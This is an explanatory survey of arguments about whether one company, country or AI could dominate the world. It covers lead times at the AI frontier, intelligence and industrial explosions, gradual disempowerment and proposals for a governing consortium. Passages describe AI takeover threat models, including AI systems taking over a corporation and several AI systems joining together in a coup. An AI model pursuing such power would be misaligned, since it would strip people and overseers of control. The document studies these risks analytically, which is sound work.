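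One writer argued that a single corporation could pull ahead even in a soft takeoff. The Industrial Revolution seemed to count against him, since nobody had taken over the world during it. He answered that spies and imitators then had decades to work and a whole economy to copy from. In a soft takeoff, he argued, a corporation could keep its ideas secret, and its rivals would have only months or years to steal them. It would lose money by not selling its ideas, but it could attract talent and investment, collect more data from its users, and lobby for regulations that keep competitors out.

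In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021; DSA means "decisive strategic advantage"), he withdrew the main step of this argument, explaining that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the world produces 100 ideas a year and one company has 300 that nobody else knows, the company is three years ahead. If the world starts producing 1,000 ideas a year and the company still has only those 300, its lead shrinks to less than four months. The lead needed to dominate the world may have fallen to a tenth of its former length, but the company's actual lead has fallen by the same factor, so it is no closer to dominance.

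Kokotajlo compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Published research is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the first car's acceleration, that car's lead in time shrinks a lot. For a leader that depends mostly on other people's discoveries, staying three years ahead throughout a soft takeoff would be about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

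Kokotajlo thought the result could be different if one corporation did about 30% of the strategically relevant research when takeoff began, and guessed that this share would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. In a simple model where the corporation has always produced 30% of the world's ideas and kept them secret, while everyone else publishes, its rivals know 70% of what it knows. If the stock of ideas doubles every year, they are about six months behind, and if it doubles every month, they are about two weeks behind. The corporation has 43% more ideas than its rivals in both cases, but the model can't show whether that is enough to take over the world.

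A reader of the review suggested that the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas, not time. Another pointed out that espionage and leaks may not speed up as much as AI research, which would make hoarding ideas easier than in the past. Kokotajlo partly agreed with both and still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier technological revolutions.

Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think this was plausible for a corporation. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He had imagined a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, with much better technology than ordinary lobbyists have, rather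 than fighting the United States.

Here the old argument about a self-improving machine becomes one about which large organisation holds the lead and who controls it. But Kokotajlo usually imagined that AI systems had already taken over the corporation, so he was not yet expecting human rulers. By 2021 he thought the most plausible catastrophe was a version of Christiano's second story, in which powerful AI systems join together to launch a coup.

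### The frontier in 2026

No developer has recently had the best public model for long. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

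Those changes were between models, and many happened within one company. By the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI had the top model for all but about three weeks between August 2025 and mid-June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led from 18 November until OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it on 11 December. But OpenAI's margin was often tiny. In June its best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's scored 161.0, each with an uncertainty range of about eleven points. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on a different index in early September.

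The gap between countries is wider. American companies have made all the leading models since August 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max has the best Chinese score in Epoch's table, 153.2 in May 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.4 six months earlier.

Another measure of diffusion is how quickly the frontier's abilities appear in open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can download and run. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. It puts the gap since January 2026 at four months. In later figures for particular skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer gaps of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills (October 2026).

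Both the overall gaps and the seven-week figure depend on public tests, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize their models for these. *How far behind are open models?* compares public with private tests and concludes that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests show. Some of this difference may come from faults at the companies that host open models for private testing. Even a gap of eight months, though, is much shorter than the American nuclear monopoly.

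### Does close competition rule out a winner?

Public rankings may not reflect what a company has in private. Epoch's table lists an unreleased mathematical system from Google DeepMind without a score, and a laboratory that kept its best general model for its own use could be much further ahead than outsiders knew. Close competition between companies also does little to stop their government from dominating. If the American government took over or coordinated the leading American laboratories, it would have the country's lead of about six months over China.

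Six months falls within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, the four-month lag of open models is at the range's lower edge, and seven weeks is well below it. But his corrected argument requires the leader to keep the lead while everyone speeds up. A short lead would matter more if progress became very fast, though the leader would still have to turn better software into factories or weapons.

AI that automates AI research is the most likely cause of such acceleration. Each month of a developer's lead would then represent more research, though the lead would not necessarily grow longer, because a rival on the same path would get the same speed-up a little later. After a sixteenfold speed-up, a two-month lead would equal 32 months of research at the original pace.

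For the lead in time to grow as well, the leader must gain something the rival doesn't get when it reaches the same point. The leader might use its early profits to buy up scarce chips, or stop publishing research the rival had relied on. Governments could also widen the gap by cutting off the rival's chip supply or protecting the leader's secrets better.

The laboratories have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervised the work. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Both companies were assessing their own systems, and Anthropic used its own models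 to make the ratings. AI could also lead a quarter of the work without speeding up research much, if people still do the slowest steps.

Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that AI helps researchers build better AI, but that each improvement does not yet produce enough further improvement to keep the process going by itself. In Yudkowsky's comparison, the nuclear pile is still below the threshold. This is evidence that an intelligence explosion has not begun, but it does not show how far off the threshold is, or whether several laboratories would cross it at about the same time. The two companies' reports came out in the same month, which suggests that neither is alone in automating research.

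### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose control without any one AI system pulling far ahead. Jan Kulveit and co-authors set out the current version of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), building on concerns that Christiano and Critch had raised. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions can prosper without most people's cooperation, and people lose much of their bargaining power.

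Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. People who no longer earn wages have less money to influence politics. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has more reason to listen to those companies than to voters, and AI-produced media can make the change seem normal or desirable. No AI has to plan a takeover for this to happen. Making each system obey its owner would not prevent it, because owners would still be under pressure to hand over more decisions or lose to competitors who did.

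However, people would begin this process with votes, property and armies, and could use them to tax automated companies or keep humans in important posts. They could also use AI to notice what was happening and coordinate a response. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that people would do this reliably, since each step of the process would bring real benefits and a country that held back could fall behind. Their forecast therefore depends as much on how well governments cooperate as on how AI behaves.

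Most people could lose power through gradual disempowerment, but who would gain it depends on whether AI systems stay obedient. If they stopped doing what anyone intended, no human would be in control. A ruler whose AI systems stayed obedient, and who therefore no longer needed soldiers or officials to cooperate, could be harder to remove than any in the past.

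## What do the essays on preparing for an intelligence explosion expect?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat gradual disempowerment as one of about ten problems that AI could bring within a few years of one another. Will MacAskill is a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement. Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper in March 2025.

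MacAskill and Moorhouse think a few people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, and that the world would have little time to prevent this. They reject what they call an "all or nothing" view, in which humans either fail to align superintelligence and lose everything, or succeed and let it solve their other problems.

### A century in a decade

The essays illustrate how little time there might be with a thought experiment in which the century after 1925 runs at ten times its real speed. The United States drops its first atomic bomb three months after the Manhattan Project starts. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People still think at their usual speed, so they have only as much time to think as if they had lived through the real century awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

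The case that AI could cause such a speed-up starts from two growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution working remotely. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much computation in their largest training runs, and better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective. Together these raise "effective training compute" more than tenfold a year.

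Developers can use this gain to make models smarter or cheaper to run. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that they use all of it to make models of the same ability cheaper. The price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 500-fold in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the AI workforce could grow 25-fold a year. This growth of 2,400% a year is 600 times the rate for human researchers.

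This growth makes little difference to science while AI does only a small share of the research. It matters once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps much sooner. They noted that the length of the machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR, which measures this, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). However, the test tasks are neater than real research because someone has already chosen the question and feedback comes quickly.

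The paper gives a conservative and an aggressive scenario for the ten years after AI matches human researchers.

| Yearly growth | Recent | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4.5× | none | 2× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3× | 2.5× | 5× |
| Computation for running models | 2.5× | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | at least 25× | 5× | 25× |
| Rise in AI research effort over ten years | | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ |

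The aggressive scenario includes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms. There is no such loop in the conservative scenario, where training runs have already stopped growing.

To turn research effort into technological progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast. Dividing by *A*^2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year.

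Progress at ten times that rate requires research effort to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Over a decade, effort rises about 620-fold in total, or close to one doubling a year. In the conservative scenario it rises ten-million-fold, which by the paper's calculation would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress. (One passage in the paper says ten-billion-fold, but the table and the growth model use ten million.) A century of progress in a decade therefore doesn't depend on a software feedback loop, because even the conservative scenario has far more growth in research effort than is needed.

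### Can thinking replace experiments?

The formula leaves out the laboratories, materials and time that experiments need. If these count for 30% of research and do not grow, AI effort has to make an initial jump almost four times as large and then grow faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a tenfold increase in the total effort required, and the conservative scenario still exceeds this higher requirement about a thousandfold.

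In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Phil Trammell with a harder objection, that some experiments have to happen one after another, so beyond a certain point extra researchers have almost nothing useful to do. If progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth only from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. They accept that this makes their conclusion less clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

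The footnote may understate the problem, since effort would reach that level only at the end of the decade. If effort grew by the same factor each year, technological growth would average about 10.6% a year, and the decade would bring roughly 70 years of progress rather than 100. That would still be an extraordinary change, but the estimate doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

The essays answer the objection that experiments would limit progress by arguing that abundant AI reasoning would make experiments much more productive. AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the most informative experiments, and could reuse old data or run simulations. Robots could later carry out more experiments. The essays also argue that a century of progress, averaged across fields, doesn't require every field to speed up. Medicine and particle physics could make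 no progress if mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced fast enough.

This last reply supports the claim about the average, but it is less useful for predicting who would dominate. A country or company needs better weapons, robots and factories to overpower its rivals, and engineers have to build and test those. Progress mostly in mathematics might not change the balance of power much. The paper also predicts an industrial explosion, but that prediction depends on robotics, which needs physical work.

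### AI takeover among the grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if decisions about it could noticeably change how good the future is. They set the threshold at a thousandth of the difference in value between painless human extinction and a civilisation whose members all cooperate to produce the best outcome. Their list is broad:

- AI takeover.
- Highly destructive technologies, such as engineered diseases, swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals.
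- Concentration of power, for instance in a ruler whose automated army and officials never disobey.
- Value lock-in, where a regime preserves its ideology by storing a perfectly loyal AI and making fresh copies of it.
- AI agents and digital minds, including whether some AI systems deserve legal rights.
- Space governance, since whoever first claims the solar system's resources could dominate everyone else without a war.
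- Competitive pressures that reward recklessness or lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI.
- Damage to public reasoning, whether from AI propaganda or from people refusing to listen to good AI advice.
- Abundance, where the challenge is to share enormous new wealth.
- Discoveries that nobody has yet imagined.

AI takeover comes first in the list, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say there are reasonable arguments that it is the default outcome without a concerted effort to prevent it. They spend only about a page on it because other writers have covered it at length, though they think it still gets far too little attention. The paper gives no probability for AI takeover or human takeover, so its range of topics is evidence that they wanted to widen the subject, but not that they had changed their forecasts.

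The essays argue that the danger of people using AI to seize power would probably come before the danger of AI seizing power by itself. AI could take over a country more easily with help from people who already have power there, so a system too weak to seize power alone might still be strong enough to help a president or a chief executive do so. This claim about timing is compatible with AI takeover being more likely overall.

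### What alignment would leave open

If a group of officials used moderately advanced AI to take control of a country, a superintelligence that arrived a year later might be able to find a way to restore the balance of power. But the group would control it and would have no reason to ask it for one.

Some agreements are also easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think each country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to share, so the promise must bind the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very hard, though AI might help enforce it.

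The same problem arises within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take over their government, but people who later get close to that much power will resist limits on it. Elections and changes of chief executive are also slow, so whoever is in office when an intelligence explosion begins may still be there when it ends.

For these reasons, MacAskill and Moorhouse give priority to work that cannot wait for superintelligence. They want data centres and the chip supply chain to be spread across democratic countries, many people to have access to the best models, and responsible people to run governments and AI companies. Machine-learning researchers could help by refusing to work for reckless employers, but they would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs.

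The essays also recommend that developers decide in advance how AI should act in a constitutional crisis, including how confident it should be that a president's order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Rules for outer space are another early priority, because countries may negotiate a major agreement by about 2027, and the last one has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years. Preparations for nanotechnology can mostly wait, because it will probably arrive late enough for AI to help with them.

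### Software, chips and factories

Who gains power also depends on what AI needs to keep improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. AI that writes better software can use it after about three months, the time it takes to train a new model. Better chip designs take many months to have an effect, because factories must adopt the technology and make enough chips. Building more chip factories takes years.

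The essays expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data they need. Chip production would come last because it requires advanced robots. Each feedback loop would probably continue as the next one began, which gives three kinds of intelligence explosion.

| Intelligence explosion | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Possible gain in effective computation | Who would have power |
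|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% | about 10¹² | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States; possibly a single company |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% | about 10¹⁸ | The same owners, along with chip suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | about 90% | about 10²³ | Many countries and companies, including ones in China and the Gulf states that can expand industry quickly |

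These probabilities don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles. They come from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note by the same three people, who warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

Software progress speeds up if doubling the research put into it more than doubles the output. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In a simple model where AI research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the last if the value is 1.2. If it is 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and the explosion soon ends. The range is therefore too wide to determine whether a software explosion would happen.

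Even a successful software explosion might be modest. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in March 2025 Davidson thought three years of AI progress would most likely be compressed into one, and possibly ten.

A software explosion is the type of intelligence explosion most likely to put one company in control, since everything the company needs could be in its own data centres. But in one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows. They count that gain as equal to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. To go much further, the company would need more and better chips, so its suppliers and their governments could demand something in return. But most of those governments are American allies, and several rely on the United States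 for protection, so it would be hard for them to refuse.

If progress needed new factories too, the leading AI company would matter less, and countries that could build quickly would matter more. Authoritarian states might do well because they can save and invest more of their output and ignore objections to construction.

### Could the leading project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if one project gained an overwhelming lead. If alignment works, somebody must decide whom the first AGI will obey. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then also control the systems that the AGI builds.

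If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage unless others stopped it. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It could also give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. In that sense it would be a de facto world government, even if it had never intended to rule.

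How likely this is depends on how fast, long and concentrated the intelligence explosion is. If it is slow, other governments may have time to react. If it is short, progress may slow while rivals are still close enough to compete. If it isn't concentrated, the project needs outside help to keep it going, and rivals may withhold that help. Forethought concludes only that we can't rule out a very fast, long and concentrated explosion, which is a reason to plan for a world government but not to expect one.

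A private company is the least likely to reach this position. Its government begins with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the company's power becomes obvious. A state that runs its own project has no authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or cut off parts needed for chipmaking until it shared its models. An international consortium would be harder to stop because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and its members might include every country in the chip supply chain.

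Forethought's note nevertheless says that taking this possibility seriously makes a consortium more desirable. If the first project is going to govern the world, it matters most that it not become a dictatorship, and several governments with real control could resist one that turned authoritarian. In a company, the AI might answer to a chief executive who could outwit or ignore the board. The note presents these as weakly held views on unfinished work, and it does not claim that a consortium would be best overall.

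The consortium it describes would consist of democracies, which would renegotiate its temporary rules after a set number of years. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries did not have far more votes per person than large ones. If shares changed with population instead, a country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

The case for leaving out other countries is more controversial. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion adds only about one or two more. By this measure, moving from one ruler to ten counts as much as moving from 800 million people to eight billion, and those left out could reasonably reject this measure.

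They might also steal the consortium's models or attack its data centres before it became too powerful. The note therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the consortium will respect their sovereignty. But assurances from a project that nobody can resist would be hard to believe, for the same reason that a winning superpower's promise to share would be.

### Would preparing now help?

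In an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a reader named Greg objected that AI takeover makes the other challenges almost irrelevant. He put the probability of takeover at about 90% if anyone builds superintelligence, and said nobody had shown that alignment is possible even in principle. If he is right, rules about who controls superintelligence are useless, because no human will control it. He wanted a global ban on building it and complained that the paper never mentioned a pause.

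Moorhouse replied that a problem can threaten everything without deserving all the effort. He said a car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin it, but the couple shouldn't spend their whole budget on car safety. Greg answered that crashes are rare. He thought a better comparison was a wedding where one of the couple is about to join a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list expect to be fatal.

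Moorhouse also compared someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If extra work is equally effective on every problem, the more worried person should value preventing takeover sixty times as highly as the less worried person does. The more worried person should still value the other preparations about 40% as highly as the less worried person does (40 ÷ 99), because those preparations matter if there is no takeover, which the more worried person thinks is 40% likely. At Greg's 90% chance of takeover, the figure falls to about 10%. Greg would put it even lower, since he thought survival would depend mostly on things nobody can control.

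Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely AI takeover is. Moorhouse thought humanity would more likely than not avoid a full AI takeover, and the case for broad preparation depends on there being at least a substantial chance that it will. He accepted that the paper should perhaps have been clearer that pausing was an option.

Greg raised a stronger objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion that starting the intelligence explosion earlier might make it slower at its peak. They had reasoned that faster progress on algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later. Greg called this reckless because nobody knows how good AI must be before it can keep improving itself. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless if it accidentally made a software explosion come sooner or become more likely, and said that developers should measure and report how much AI was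 speeding up their research.

People also can't prepare for problems they can't foresee, and someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next century would have missed many of its main challenges. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, so they favour measures that would help with almost any problem, such as training officials to use AI and building tools that check arguments or make forecasts. They argue that much of this would cost little if no explosion came, and that waiting for proof would leave no time to act. That argument works well for training officials, but less well for an international consortium, which would be expensive to set up and could itself become the world government that outsiders fear.

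## Could the country or company that leads in AI outgrow the rest of the world?

A country with the best AI software would still need factories, power stations and machines to dominate the rest of the world. It might get them without threatening anyone. If its economy grew fast enough for long enough, it would eventually produce almost all of the world's output, and other countries would have little left to bargain with. Tom Davidson examined this possibility for Forethought in August 2025 and raised several of the main objections to it.

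His argument depends on AI doing physical work as well as office work. Today a country that builds more factories soon runs out of people to work in them, so each extra investment adds less output. If robots could do the work and also build more robots, a country could turn its output into more workers.

### From human workers to robot factories

Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar call the result an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth in physical production as AI-directed robots and factories build more of themselves. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, they expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but even if it had a perfect robot, it would need years to make millions of copies.

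In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and tell them how to work better, and AI could also plan the work of whole factories. They guess that this would roughly double what each worker produces. Better organisation might triple output again, since the best firms today are about three times as productive as the average. The number of manual workers could also double as AI took over office jobs. Together these gains would multiply output by about 12, which they round down to 10. This could happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Tenfold may be too high, since some of the best firms owe their success to better equipment or locations, which good advice can't supply.

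Robots then replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimated how quickly the first robots could double in number, given today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to run it. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. AI managers might make this two to four times faster.

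The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night at the pace of a very good worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly would lengthen this to a year or two, though savings on human engineers and managers could shorten it again. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a doubling time of about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots, although one of their appendices ends with "a few years".

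The number of robots would double faster as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how quickly costs have fallen in other industries and concluded that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and so on. After just under six years there are about 260,000 times as many robots, and their number doubles in less than a week. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, reaching that speed takes almost ten years. By then there are about a billion times as many robots, which is roughly as many as Davidson and Hadshar think the Earth could power.

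The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small objects are quicker to make than large ones, and small organisms reproduce faster. Some bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how short robot doubling times could become. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can copy itself in days, but they don't have to produce steel or computer chips. The estimate also extrapolates from ordinary industries far beyond anything they have gone through. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if one kind of machine or infrastructure got cheaper more slowly, it could hold back all the rest.

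### What do today's industries suggest?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder got a similar starting speed from much more detailed data. Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

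An economy with a single product shows the principle:

growth rate = share of output reinvested ÷ capital needed per unit of yearly output

Suppose $1.40 of machinery produces $1 of new machinery a year after repairs. If the owners reinvest everything, their stock grows continuously at about 71% a year and doubles in just under a year. If they reinvest half, doubling takes nearly two years. Binder did a similar calculation for all 402 industries at once, using John von Neumann's method for finding an economy's maximum growth rate. He found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it gave half its output to human consumers, it would double every 20 months.

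Binder argues that today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. His calculation assumes no new science, and even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the result. Using solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

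The one-year doubling time applies to an economy that has already automated everything. Binder also modelled the transition, using a simpler version of the tables with 71 sectors, and found that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Machine tools would be scarce, and investors would bid against one another for equipment and construction workers. Prices of physical goods might rise at first, and factories might employ more people for a while.

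In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots manufacturers could be making each year by the end of 2030. They look at how many are made now, and suppose that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand is almost unlimited.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable yearly output, end of 2030 | Higher but plausible output |
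|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | about 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged | about 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drone | about 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The trend for humanoid robots is unreliable because it starts from so few robots, and buyers want most of them for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, takes about eight years to double.

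A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although an American carmaker could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so all of current output would supply only 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that manufacturers could increase reducer production 10- to 30-fold if demand were high enough.

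If each humanoid did the work of six people, a year's production of ten million would replace only 60 million of the billions of people who do physical work. But the study mostly leaves out robots that build robots and assumes that ordinary human managers run the factories, so it describes the first few years better than the later ones. It is compatible with Binder's slow start but gives little evidence for or against weekly doublings.

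The leader in AI software might not be the leader in robots. China builds factories faster, the Chinese company Unitree makes about 40% of the world's four-legged robots, and Chinese suppliers of gear reducers are expanding aggressively. This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern that an industrial explosion could favour authoritarian countries.

### Why would the leader pull away?

However fast the leading country grows, its share of world output keeps rising only if it keeps growing faster than the rest of the world. If every automated economy doubles once a year, a country that starts two years before an equal rival has four times the rival's output, as Binder points out, but the ratio stays at four once the rival starts.

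Davidson argues that it might, because growth could become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as the economy grows. An economy that produces more can build more AI systems and robots, which then produce still more. His simplest model has no trade or copying between countries, and each country's output follows the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is its starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. In this model the growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. With *k* = 0.001 and starting outputs of 60 and 40, the leader begins by growing at 6% a year and the follower at 4%.

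| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the end. After ten years the leader has gained only nine percentage points, and a rival might not notice anything unusual. The equation gives infinite output shortly after year 16.5, so it must stop being true before then. The outcome depends on how fast growth becomes before it reaches physical limits. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it, and he finds this plausible because he expects advanced machinery to be able to double in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

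The equation also assumes that a country grows faster simply because it is bigger. That could be true if a country learned to make better robots by producing more of them. But if its rivals could learn the same lessons by studying its robots, the leader's size would help it much less.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone got AGI at the same time and the rest of the world formed a trading bloc without it, the bloc would pull away. With the same value of *k* and starting outputs of 25 and 75, the American share falls to 10% after ten years and to about 1% after thirteen.

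The leader needs more than half of world output before it can trade only on its own terms. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share can't rise eightfold from 25%, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have 8/(8 + 3) of the total, or about 73%. China might pass half instead if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a lot of new industry. The United States and its allies already produce more than half between them, so they wouldn't need an initial jump if they acted as a bloc.

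But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on firms in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States had more than half of world output before, it would still have more than half. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that left it on course to outgrow everyone.

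A country might accept the cost if its economy grew fast enough. An economy that doubles every year recovers from a fall to one-third in about 19 months, and one that doubles every week recovers in 11 days. But the example assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. A leader that depended on a few foreign suppliers could lose more than those suppliers, which would have the most bargaining power early on, while the leader's growth was still slow. Needing foreign suppliers therefore makes dominance more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

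### Can the leader stop others from copying?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technology, while everyone else can copy it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they adopted existing technology. In AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its results improved with more computation.

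A government that wanted to keep other countries from copying its technology would have to block sales as well as spying. Foreign developers can train their own models on the answers of any AI system they can pay to use, and foreign engineers can take apart any robot or chip they can buy. The leading country's companies would be eager to sell these products, and a government that banned the sales would make its country poorer in the short run to gain a larger share of world output later.

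Davidson also expects AI companies to sell abroad because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. If German workers followed instructions from American AI to build better robots with their existing machines, the first advanced robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. A single American AI company might charge enough to keep most of the profit, but if several competed for German customers, the German manufacturers might keep most of it. The United States could ban these sales, but its companies would lose revenue and perhaps lose the market to Chinese AI.

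The robots would not necessarily belong to the country where they are located. Davidson notes that American companies might gradually buy up foreign factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy new products. But he thinks stopping technology from spreading abroad would take a very large and well-coordinated effort, which would conflict with many Americans' belief in free trade and in fairness towards other democracies. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, but Davidson thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would, by extending their controls on chip exports until authoritarian countries fell far behind.

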